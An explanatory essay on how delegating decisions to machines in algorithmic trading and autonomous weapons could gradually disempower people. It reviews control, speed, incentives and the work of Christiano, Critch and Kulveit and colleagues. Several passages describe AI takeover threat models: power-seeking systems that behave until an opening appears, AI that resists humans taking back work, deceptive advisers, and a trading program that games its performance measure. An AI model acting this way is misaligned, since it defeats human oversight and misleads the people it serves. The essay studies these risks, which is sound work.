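# Gradual disempowerment through delegated autonomy in algorithmic trading and autonomous weapons

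## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Delegated autonomy is the authority people give a machine to choose and carry out actions within set limits, without human approval of each one. Financial markets and armed forces both rely on it. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of the timing, price, size and choice of orders. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some researchers fear that many such handovers, each sensible for the firm or army that makes it, could end in gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over society's main systems.

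Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the afternoon. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's trader gives the order to a program, with instructions to keep its sales below a tenth of the shares traded in any minute and to accept no less than $48 a share. The program splits the order into several hundred pieces and chooses when to send each piece and at what price. The trader has decided what to sell and within which limits, but could not predict what the program will do ten minutes later.

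A crew that launches the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, hands over a different decision. In *Army of None*, a talk on his book about autonomous weapons, Scharre says the Harpy can search over hundreds of kilometers and stay above an area for up to two and a half hours. The crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is, as long as they think the area is likely to contain some. The drone then finds and attacks them.

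### Three meanings of "autonomy"

People would call both machines autonomous, but the word obscures how they differ. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an essay for military readers, Scharre (2015) found that writers use it for three unrelated things: the task the machine performs, the machine's complexity, and what it leaves people to do.

A mine and a toaster both work by a simple mechanical switch, and both operate without further human input once someone has set them. The mine is more dangerous only because of the task it performs.

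A system's complexity does not determine its authority to act. A stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, is one line of logic, while a trading model trained on years of prices may contain millions of adjustable numbers. Either can sell shares without a person approving the sale, but a complex model that only produces forecasts cannot sell any. So better AI does not by itself move authority away from people; someone has to grant it. For the same reason, Scharre calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term, since even in an autonomous car a passenger still picks the destination.

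In recent software, a program's complexity and its authority are harder to separate. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of AI agents, which are programs that break a goal into steps and carry them out. At the lowest level, the AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. One level below the top, developers still decide which functions the agent has, but the agent chooses which to use, when and how. At the top, the agent writes and runs new code, and the system has control. Complexity and authority rise together on this scale. Buyers don't have to give a capable agent broad authority, but they have a reason to, because much of its appeal is that it needs fewer instructions. This matters for trading agents, AI systems that form and carry out their own trading plan towards a goal, unlike the pension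 fund's program, which follows fixed rules.

### In, on and out of the loop

Standard terms describe the part people still play in a decision. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. A bank's software might spot an underpriced bond and fill in the order, then wait for a trader to approve it. For weapons, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on each attack.

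With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The pension fund's trader is in this position if the trading desk has a kill switch, a control that cancels the program's orders and stops it from acting. The crew of a US warship with the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, is in the same position. In its automatic mode, the gun fires at anything whose altitude, speed and radar signature meet certain criteria. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that crews of such defensive guns can cancel or suspend an attack.

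"Out of the loop" means that the machine acts and nobody can intervene. The usual military example is the Harpy when it is searching for a target. The nearest case in markets is high-frequency trading, which profits from reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second, so the trade is over before a person could see the price that triggered it.

These positions depend on which decision one asks about. Staff at a high-frequency firm can shut the program down at any time, so they are on the loop for the day's trading but out of it for each order. The Phalanx has an automatic mode because more missiles may arrive than people can handle, and in such an attack a sailor may be able to switch it off but have no time to judge whether to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of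 semi-autonomous weapons. That category includes "fire and forget" missiles, whose targets are picked by a person but which nobody can call back after launch.

### How an electronic market works

An exchange's computer keeps an order book for each share, which lists the price and quantity of every standing offer to buy or sell. If the best offer to buy is for 300 shares at $49.98 and the best offer to sell is at $50.02, no trade takes place until somebody accepts the other side's price. If a program now sells 1,000 shares at whatever price it can get, the computer matches it with the highest offers to buy first. The program sells 300 shares at $49.98, 400 at $49.95 and 300 at $49.90, so the sale itself lowers the price by eight cents.

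Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that quote a price to buy and a slightly higher price to sell, and profit from the difference. They supply liquidity, the ability to trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity can vanish because market makers who fear a loss can cancel their quotes or move them far from the last price. If they had done that a second earlier, the same 1,000 shares might have sold at $49 or $45. A selling program's effect on the price therefore depends on what other firms' programs are doing at that moment, most of which its owner cannot see.

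### From finding a target to attacking it

An attack also follows a series of steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain" or the "detect-to-engage" sequence, a term also recorded by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). First, a sensor detects a radar echo, a source of heat or a shape on video. A person or a program tracks the object and identifies it as a tank or a tractor, enemy or friend. The next step is selection, the decision to attack this object rather than another. Somebody then chooses when to fire, and the weapon travels to the target, often steering itself at the end.

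Machines took over parts of this sequence long ago. Scharre recounts that a German torpedo in the Second World War homed in on the sound of ships' propellers. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it finds, tracks, identifies and prioritizes potential targets, times the shot and guides itself to the target, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. Nearly all of the debate over autonomous weapons is about that decision.

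### Why the definition is in dispute

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as systems that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The U.S. Department of Defense defines them in almost the same words, as systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Yet governments have no agreed definition for use in international talks, and they disagree about what the words cover.

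In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon needs a sensor and a "target profile", but not AI. A target profile is a generalized description of a target, such as the heat signature or shape of a type of vehicle. A mine that reacts to weight is a crude example of such a weapon, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines. People who disagree about whether autonomous weapons are a century old or still to come may simply be defining them differently.

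"Select" is harder to define. The ICRC emphasizes that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The Pentagon treats the selection as human if an operator chooses a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, even if the weapon sorts out the individual tanks. Naming a model of tank and letting the weapon look for examples does not qualify. The chair of the treaty talks on these weapons drew a similar line, according to a United Nations transcript, between a formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. Just Security describes a case that falls in between. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then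 hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

A weapon can be classified by what it is able to do or by how its owners use it, and the Pentagon's definitions draw on both criteria. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. The Altius could arguably fit either definition, and its owners could move it from one category to the other by changing an instruction, without new hardware.

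The definition of an autonomous weapon matters in the treaty talks because a weapon outside the definition would also escape any rule built on it. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the governmental experts who negotiate there, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A weapon must do all three to be covered, so a state might argue that its weapon falls outside the definition because people do the identifying. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from a group that monitors the talks, records that the chair added a paragraph to address the concern that "identify" would narrow the scope. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegates had also argued over "lethal", on the ground that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than a property of the weapon itself.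 The word is still in the draft, but the chair has removed the sentence that defined it.

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons deliberately excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions that a person must then approve. An army could therefore let software draw up its whole list of targets without using an autonomous weapon under this definition.

### What counts as control

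Whether people control a weapon depends on more than how it is classified. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues instead that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control during use, and that armies may have to run these systems at human speed. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, ask for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators.

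All of these standards concern the use of a particular weapon. A test that also covers trading, and can be applied to a task over years, needs to be broader. People control a delegated task if they can understand what the system does, change its course in time, and take the task back.

The pension fund's trader understands the program if they know roughly how it will behave in a falling market and would notice if it did something else, even if they can't foresee every move. This is easier when the program follows two fixed rules than when it is a model that has learned its own.

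Whether people can stop a machine in time depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose that staff at a trading firm need ten seconds to notice a fault and press the kill switch. The firm loses $1,000 if its program is losing $100 a second, but $10 million if it is losing $1 million a second, and it may not survive the larger loss even though the switch worked. If a missile can't be redirected after launch, people can only intervene before then.

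Taking the task back is the hardest part to check, because organizations seldom have to do it. It requires people who still know how to do the work, equipment that lets them do it, and an organization that can withstand the consequences. Formal authority to resume a task is of little use to an organization if using it would be ruinous. A firm that dismissed its traders years ago can switch off its program, but then it stops trading. A ship's crew can take the Phalanx out of automatic mode, but may then be unable to stop a salvo of missiles.

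People lose control in a single incident when they misunderstand the system or act too late. For example, a faulty trading program might buy for twenty minutes when it should sell, until staff find the error and stop it. Such an incident can bankrupt a company, and with weapons it can kill people, but those in charge can still repair the system, restrict it or do without it afterwards. Control is lost for good when they can no longer take the task back, which can happen without any accident. The machines may work well for years while the people who knew the job retire and rivals adapt to machine speed, until no firm or army could return to the old way without falling too far behind. Theories of gradual disempowerment are about this slower loss, so crashes and mistaken attacks are only indirect evidence for them. A series of accidents after which people regained control each time would even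 count against these theories, unless every recovery left the machines with slightly more control than before.

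## How could people lose control without anyone intending it?

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned that people might lose control of their machines even if the machines never rebelled. By 2025 later writers had developed his warning into a theory about whole economies and states.

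### Machines too fast to correct

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may react too slowly to change what a machine does, just as a driver with good brakes can still hit a wall by braking too late. He was disputing a common belief of his day, that people can always step in because they built the machine. He granted that they may eventually work out how any machine behaves, but it might finish its task long before they do, and criticism would then have no effect.

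Machines that learn are even harder to follow. Wiener described checkers programs that could outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer chose which features of a position the program evaluated, but the program itself adjusted the weight of each feature based on the games it had won and lost. It could therefore arrive at a strategy the programmer had not foreseen.

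An off switch doesn't help people who don't know when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they can't sense where their limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximizes output. Its owner could stop production any day, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have.

He applied the same reasoning to war. A learning machine that decides when to launch missiles would have to train on war games, because humanity would not survive enough real wars to supply the data. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

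In all these cases, people understand the machine too late or stop it too late. The obvious remedy is to watch more closely. A monthly sales report, for example, would have saved the bottle factory. Loss of control would last only if something made closer watching stop working.

### When the measurements go wrong

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed one reason people could lose control without anyone intending it. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. A program can try thousands of ways to raise a company's reported profit and keep the ones that work. It cannot do the same for goals that are hard to measure, such as making customers better off. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's control over resources. He argues that machine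 learning will widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

For a while, people notice when a program scores well without doing what they want, and they correct it. Suppose a pension fund's trustees judge a trading program by comparing its sale prices with the day's closing price. A program that learns by trial and error might learn to sell late in the day, which pushes the closing price down and makes its earlier sales look good. Trustees who notice this can choose a better measure. Christiano expects that these corrections will eventually become too complicated for people, who will hand them to machines as well. Those machines will also learn from something measurable, so the same problem will arise with them.

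He does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a time, and the machines' activity would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's post describes a different mechanism. Developers select AI systems that perform well in training. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would also perform well, because doing so gains it influence. Many such systems might behave as intended until a war or a cyberattack gave them an opening, and then fail together. People could also lose control without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens, and their attempt to respond might fail in the same way. No person intends this outcome, but the machines do pursue power, and Christiano wrote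 that he did not know how often training would produce such machines. The measurement problem can occur without power-seeking machines, so it is a more direct precursor of the idea of gradual disempowerment.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. He imagined a society that relies on 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop people from taking it back. He did not think this was the most likely outcome. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that in his median scenario people make AI systems follow human intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

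### Processes that nobody steers

In Christiano's account, people pursue bad measurements. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, told several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause (Critch, 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*).

The "agent-agnostic" processes of the title are ones that depend little on which agents carry out which parts, according to the definition quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. Critch considers wars and economies obvious examples. In market making, for example, a firm that insists that a person check every quote will often have out-of-date quotes and lose business to faster firms. A more cautious director can change that firm but will barely change the market.

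Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later described a "production web", in a passage that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes. In this scenario, companies automate their own work to become faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because they also respond quickly. Eventually these companies supply one another in a closed loop and no longer depend on people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. In 2024 Critch's personal estimate of the additional risk of extinction through a gradual handover of this kind was 50%, most of it between 2030 and 2040. The stories explain how such a process could work, but nobody can derive a probability from them.

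Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, named two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A "decisive" risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk builds up from smaller harms, which weaken a society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario, including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights.

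Historical precedents for an accumulative catastrophe are hard to find. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the flash crash of 2010, when automated orders accelerated a collapse in American share prices. Chin points out that the crash took minutes, but the high-frequency trading that made it possible took years to adopt. However, prices rebounded within half an hour, and Chin accepts that nobody lost autonomy or their life. The crash is therefore a precedent for a slow build-up followed by a sudden accident, but not for the irreversible part of Kasirzadeh's scenario.

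### The theory of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues put forward the most developed version of the argument. It needs neither a final collapse nor machines that seek power. The machines may even do exactly what their owners ask. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large systems serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
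2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labor and thought in order to function.
3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
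5. The systems depend on one another, so a drift in one can make the others worse. A company can use its profits to lobby for rules that make it richer still.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "explicit" alignment, in which people deliberately steer systems such as the economy, from "implicit" alignment, in which those systems serve people because they need them. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because somebody needs the customer's work too. The economy can serve people without anyone planning it, because people are both its workers and its customers. In the United States,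 consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and wages and other payments for labor have stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to handle both parts, and to make people less necessary in most kinds of work at once.

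They name four pressures that would drive this change:

- **Competition.** Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose to firms that let AI decide faster.
- **Copying.** A company can duplicate an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
- **Regulation.** Employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but face few equivalent costs for AI.
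- **Expectation.** Firms and workers invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over.

Even before machines take over a task, the last of these can remove people's ability to take it back. A bank that expects software to price all its bonds in five years has little reason to train young traders now. If the software then performs poorly, the bank will have fewer people who can do the work instead.

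### What the theory says about trading and weapons

Kulveit and colleagues mention trading only briefly in their paper, listing it with product recommendation and logistics as an area where people have already delegated "some small amount of choices" to algorithms. They add that individual people still guide most economic activity. They use algorithmic trading as an early example of delegation and do not claim that it has disempowered anyone.

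"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two ways the process might end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, and growth could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because businesses stop producing what they need. At this extreme, trading might become so fast that people could no longer take part in it, and the economy might become too complex for anyone to make informed decisions about it or regulate it.

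Speed alone would not cause people to lose control. Nobody can follow individual high-frequency trades today, yet a pension fund's trustees can still decide to hold a company's shares for ten years. The gradual disempowerment scenario requires people to lose slower decisions too, such as which companies to fund and which markets to permit.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also says little about weapons. It mentions autonomous military units as one means by which a state could tighten its hold on its citizens, and it predicts that competition between states will encourage automation in defense. It does not examine how an army delegates the choice of a target. Applying its theory to trading or weapons requires showing that delegation there weakens human influence over the wider system.

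*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that governments may not be able to keep the economy in check, because the two systems are linked. Money and political power can serve any purpose, so when one system drifts away from human interests, its influence can pull the others along. Attempts to repair one system can also put more strain on another. For example, if AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay every citizen an income, but this would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

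Kulveit and colleagues don't know how much human participation is enough, and they list tipping points among the questions that need research. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. Without such figures, their paper gives a plausible direction of change but cannot show how far society has moved in that direction, or whether a given step is reversible.

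### Dependence in companies and armies

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to companies and armed forces in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their passage on the "erosion of control" describes a company that first lets AI write emails and handle paperwork, then lets it run projects, and finally puts it in charge of departments and supply chains. As AI sets a faster pace, the company needs more AI to keep up. Its people lose the skills to run things themselves, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive.

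In this account, an army that removed its AI would put its country in danger, because it could not match a force that had AI. Governments would therefore have to rely on automated defenses. Control passes to machines without anyone seizing power, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

The three authors offer no measurements for this passage, and their comparison with power grids shows a gap in the argument. A country cannot shut down its grid without enormous harm, but engineers still understand the grid and governments still decide how it should develop. People who depend on a system lose control of it only if they can no longer redirect it. But the authors' advice shows how strong the pressure to rely on AI can be. They warn that armies may become unable to do without AI, yet they recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and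 carefully integrate AI into military command, since rivals will do the same.

### A race between two rivals

Two sensible decisions can produce a result that neither side wants. In an example with invented numbers, two rivals, which could be trading firms or armies, each choose between human review of every decision and delegation to a machine. A rival that delegates alone acts faster and takes 1.5 from the other. If both delegate, these gains cancel out. Each rival that delegates also adds a 1% chance of an accident in which each side loses 100, an average loss of 1 per side.

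| | B keeps human review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2.5, B: +0.5 |
| **A delegates** | A: +0.5, B: −2.5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B keeps human review, A gets 0 by keeping it too and 0.5 by delegating, because it gains 1.5 from being faster and loses 1 to the risk of an accident. If B delegates, A gets −2.5 by keeping human review, because it loses 1.5 to its faster rival and 1 to the risk of an accident. If A delegates too, it loses only the 2 from the two accident risks. Delegating is therefore better for A by 0.5 whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get −2, although both would have got 0 if they had kept human review.

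Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both sides judge the odds correctly and both machines work as instructed, because each side that delegates ignores the average accident loss of 1 that it imposes on its rival.

If the chance of an accident were 2%, a side that delegated would lose 2 to gain 1.5, so neither would do it. The race therefore happens only if the risk is small enough for each side to accept on its own. The example also assumes that the only benefit of delegation is an advantage over the rival. If the machines also saved each side 3 in costs, both would end at +1 and would be right to delegate. Much of the disagreement over automation in trading is about whether such savings exceed the shared risks.

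So far, the rivals could return to human review at any time. The race leads to a lasting loss of control when returning becomes expensive. Suppose both have dismissed their reviewers, and each would have to pay 30 to hire and train new ones. Returning together would save each side 2 per year, so recovering the 30 would take 15 years. A chief executive or minister who expects to stay for four years has little reason to start. Returning alone would be worse, because that side would pay the 30 and then lose another 0.5 every year to its faster rival.

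### What changes the result

Liability can stop the race. If the side whose machine causes an accident must also pay for the other side's damage, delegating costs it 2 on average instead of 1. That is more than the 1.5 it could gain, so both sides prefer human review. But liability only works on those who can pay. A firm that owns 120 would lose 100 in the accident and could pay only the remaining 20, so its average cost would be 1.2 and it would still delegate. Armies at war seldom face a court that could make them pay.

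A shared rule could also work, and both sides have reason to accept one because they prefer 0 to −2. Each would still gain 0.5 by secretly breaking it, so the expected penalty must be higher than that. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed 5. A financial regulator can demand a firm's records, but inspecting a drone like the Altius is harder because a changed instruction may be all it needs to attack without an operator's approval.

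Another solution is to make speed less valuable. If an exchange collected orders and matched them once a second, a program that reacted a thousandth of a second sooner would usually gain nothing. Once the gain from delegating alone falls below 1, the owner's accident risk outweighs it. Exchanges can adopt such a rule, but it has no equivalent in missile defense, because nobody can slow down an enemy's missile.

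Rivals who expect to meet again can restrain each other without any authority above them. Suppose each side keeps human review as long as the other does, and delegates permanently once the other has delegated. The side that delegates first gains 0.5 once and loses 2 in every later round. If p is the probability that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). The side that delegates first therefore comes out ahead only if 0.5 is greater than 2p/(1 − p), which requires p to be below 20%.

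That is encouraging, since most trading firms and most governments expect to be around next year. But the calculation assumes that each side notices a violation at once. If noticing takes ten rounds, a violation leaves the violator better off whenever p is below about 85%. And if one round of advantage is enough to eliminate the rival, the rival can't retaliate later. This is a greater danger in war than in trading, where a firm that loses money today can usually trade again tomorrow.

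### Would owners still be in charge?

One objection to the theory is that people would still own the automated companies in a production web. Shareholders can replace a company's directors, and courts enforce shareholders' rights. It is not obvious why companies that faithfully serve their shareholders would end up harming them.

The two rivals show one way this could happen. Their owners choose to delegate, and may be in full command when they do. Legal control over one company does not include control over its competitor, so the owners of both can make correct decisions and still lose money. Even then, they have lost control only if they later want to stop delegating and cannot.

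Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes another way people could lose control. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have had an effect. The investors still legally own the shares, but they can no longer tell whether the companies do what they want.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Kulveit and colleagues summarize, uses the example of the English landed aristocracy. It owned the most important asset of its time when the industrial revolution began, yet it lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports the claim that owners can lose influence during rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people, so it does not show that an entire species could lose influence to its own property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems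 might effectively own themselves, which would make the comparison closer, but this would depend on laws that people have not yet written.

### Could AI help people keep control?

Another objection is that AI good enough to run an economy could also warn people about the dangers. An AI adviser aligned with its user's goals could point out that a measurement had become misleading, or that a company was about to dismiss the last people who understood its business.

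In a comment on Christiano's post, AI researcher Carl Shulman said he thought a long period of partial control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, the slow drift described in the first half of the post would hardly have time to occur.

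Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI system follow its owner's intentions is not enough. In the case of the two rivals, an honest adviser could tell A that both sides were heading for −2, but would still have to advise A to delegate. A would have all the relevant information and lack only an agreement that B would keep.

AI could help with that too, by negotiating terms or checking that the other side has complied. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. This may be the most promising answer to the problem of speed, but people would have to delegate more control in order to keep it. A person who relies on an AI delegate can still judge its results and replace it. If the results are too complicated to judge without another AI, Christiano's problem with measurements applies again. So the objection succeeds if people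 can check good advice more easily than they could produce it themselves, and nobody has shown that they can do this for decisions about an entire economy.

### Would people let it happen?

People have often changed course after a disaster, and they might do so again once the harm from delegation became visible. Kulveit and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that companies and states would have growing incentives and means to resist a correction. In relative disempowerment, there may also be little visible harm to react to, since incomes and public services could be improving. Christiano adds that a society good at fixing small failures may never have the medium-sized accident that would persuade it to act.

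Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that make things worse. He thinks they omit feedback that would slow the process because they treat the public as passive. Workers have organized to resist new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 with demands that included rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the people AI displaces are now often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the weavers were.

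He also doubts that the process would be as uniform as the phrase "global and permanent" suggests. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds, and some may restrict it. Fear of advanced AI could also change politics before the technology arrives, an effect he calls a "social singularity". A forecast of disempowerment might therefore help to prevent it.

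This criticism identifies a real omission. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation mainly to explain why they might fail, and don't explain when they succeed. Yet some of Jedlička's evidence could support the opposing view. The attacks on machines had short-lived effects, as he acknowledges, and the looms stayed. He also describes lock-in, the process by which an early choice becomes too hard to undo, using the example of railway gauges. Lock-in is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear. Differences between countries could also help or hurt. A country that keeps human review might preserve skills that others lose, or, like the slower rival in the earlier example, it might be at a disadvantage until it gave up that review.

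Resistance also depends on who notices a loss. The weavers knew that looms were taking their livelihoods, but someone saving for a pension cannot tell whether a program or a trader chose when to sell shares, and may be glad of the lower cost. A mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon leaves victims and often witnesses. Public opposition is therefore more likely to slow delegation in warfare than in trading, although military pressure to keep delegating may also be stronger than the pressure in trading.

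Jedlička does not claim to have refuted the theory. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them, and that people could still lose control permanently. So his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about timing. If opposition forms while firms and armies still have people who can do the work, it can reverse the delegation. If it forms after those people have gone, the same protesters would have to persuade a society to take on the burden of relearning the work.

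## How much of trading do machines decide, and why?

Programs take part in most trades in shares and futures, but banks and funds rarely let an AI system decide by itself what to buy or sell. This is because a trade involves several decisions, which firms have handed over to programs one at a time.

### From splitting orders to planning trades

The pension fund that sells 100,000 shares through a program hands over very little. The program has to weigh its own effect on the price against the risk that the price falls for other reasons while it waits. Almgren and Chriss (2001), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, expressed this as a formula. The program picks the schedule with the lowest value of

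expected cost + λ × variance of cost

where λ (lambda) stands for how much the fund dislikes uncertainty. In their basic model, a program with λ at zero sells at an even pace until the deadline, and one with a higher λ sells more of the shares early. People still choose the share, the quantity, the deadline and λ. They don't see who is buying or why the program sent a piece at one moment rather than another, and they usually judge it by the average price afterwards.

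A market maker's program sets prices too. In a model by Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), from *High-Frequency Trading in a Limit Order Book*, the program works out a price r at which the firm would be equally happy to buy or sell, and quotes around it:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, q is the number of shares the firm holds, γ is its dislike of risk, σ is the volatility of the price and T − t is the time left in the trading day. Suppose s is $50 and the firm holds enough shares that the correction is three cents. The program then quotes around $49.97, which makes other traders more likely to buy from the firm and less likely to sell to it. Staff set the largest position the firm may hold, the list of shares to trade and γ. They no longer decide whether the firm is more eager to buy or to sell at a given moment, and nobody at the firm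 looks at most of the quotes the program posts and cancels.

Other programs choose the trades themselves, by a fixed rule. One might buy share-index futures when the average price of the past 50 days rises above the average of the past 200, and sell when it falls below. Staff choose the rule, the capital and the loss at which the program must stop. They can explain any trade by pointing to the rule, but they can't see how many other firms follow similar rules and will sell on the same day.

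Trading decisions become difficult to explain when they come from a model that learned from data. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, trained models on 60 years of data covering nearly 30,000 American stocks, with more than 900 signals that might predict returns. In some cases the models doubled the performance of leading strategies based on simpler statistics. Managers of a fund that uses such a model still choose the data, what to predict, how much capital to commit and the risk limits. They can find out which signals matter most on average, but may struggle to explain why the model recommends a particular share on a particular day.

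People who give a trading agent a goal, a budget and a set of tools no longer know in advance what kind of trade it will make. Parts of such an agent already exist. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, AlphaGPT, a system that the investment firm Man Group confirmed in mid-2025, comes up with trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can execute trades once an adviser has approved the transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. AlphaGPT works before the decision to trade and the UBS agents work after it, so a firm could join the two by dropping the adviser's approval, with hardly any new technology.

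The amount of money a program handles is a poor guide to how much it decides. The CFA Institute also notes that Aladdin, a platform run by the investment company BlackRock, handles risk analysis and rebalancing for more than $21 trillion in assets. Rebalancing usually means buying and selling to restore a mix of assets that somebody chose beforehand, so a program that does it is more like the pension fund's program than an agent that can invest a few million dollars as it chooses.

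Limits on position size work at every level of automation. A $10 million cap on a position restrains an agent as well as it does a two-line rule, provided the agent cannot change the cap. So a firm can still control how much it might lose on its trades even if it no longer knows the reasons for them.

### Counting automated trades

*High-Frequency Trading Activity in EU Equity Markets* (European Securities and Markets Authority, 2014) estimates that high-frequency traders accounted for either 24% or 43% of the value of trading in a sample of European shares in May 2013, depending on how they are defined. The lower figure counts only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading, which leaves out fast trading desks inside banks. The higher figure counts any firm that changed or cancelled enough of its orders in a share within a tenth of a second, which may include firms that are fast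 but are not high-frequency traders. Measured by orders instead of completed trades, the figures rise to 58% and 76%, because fast firms cancel most of their orders.

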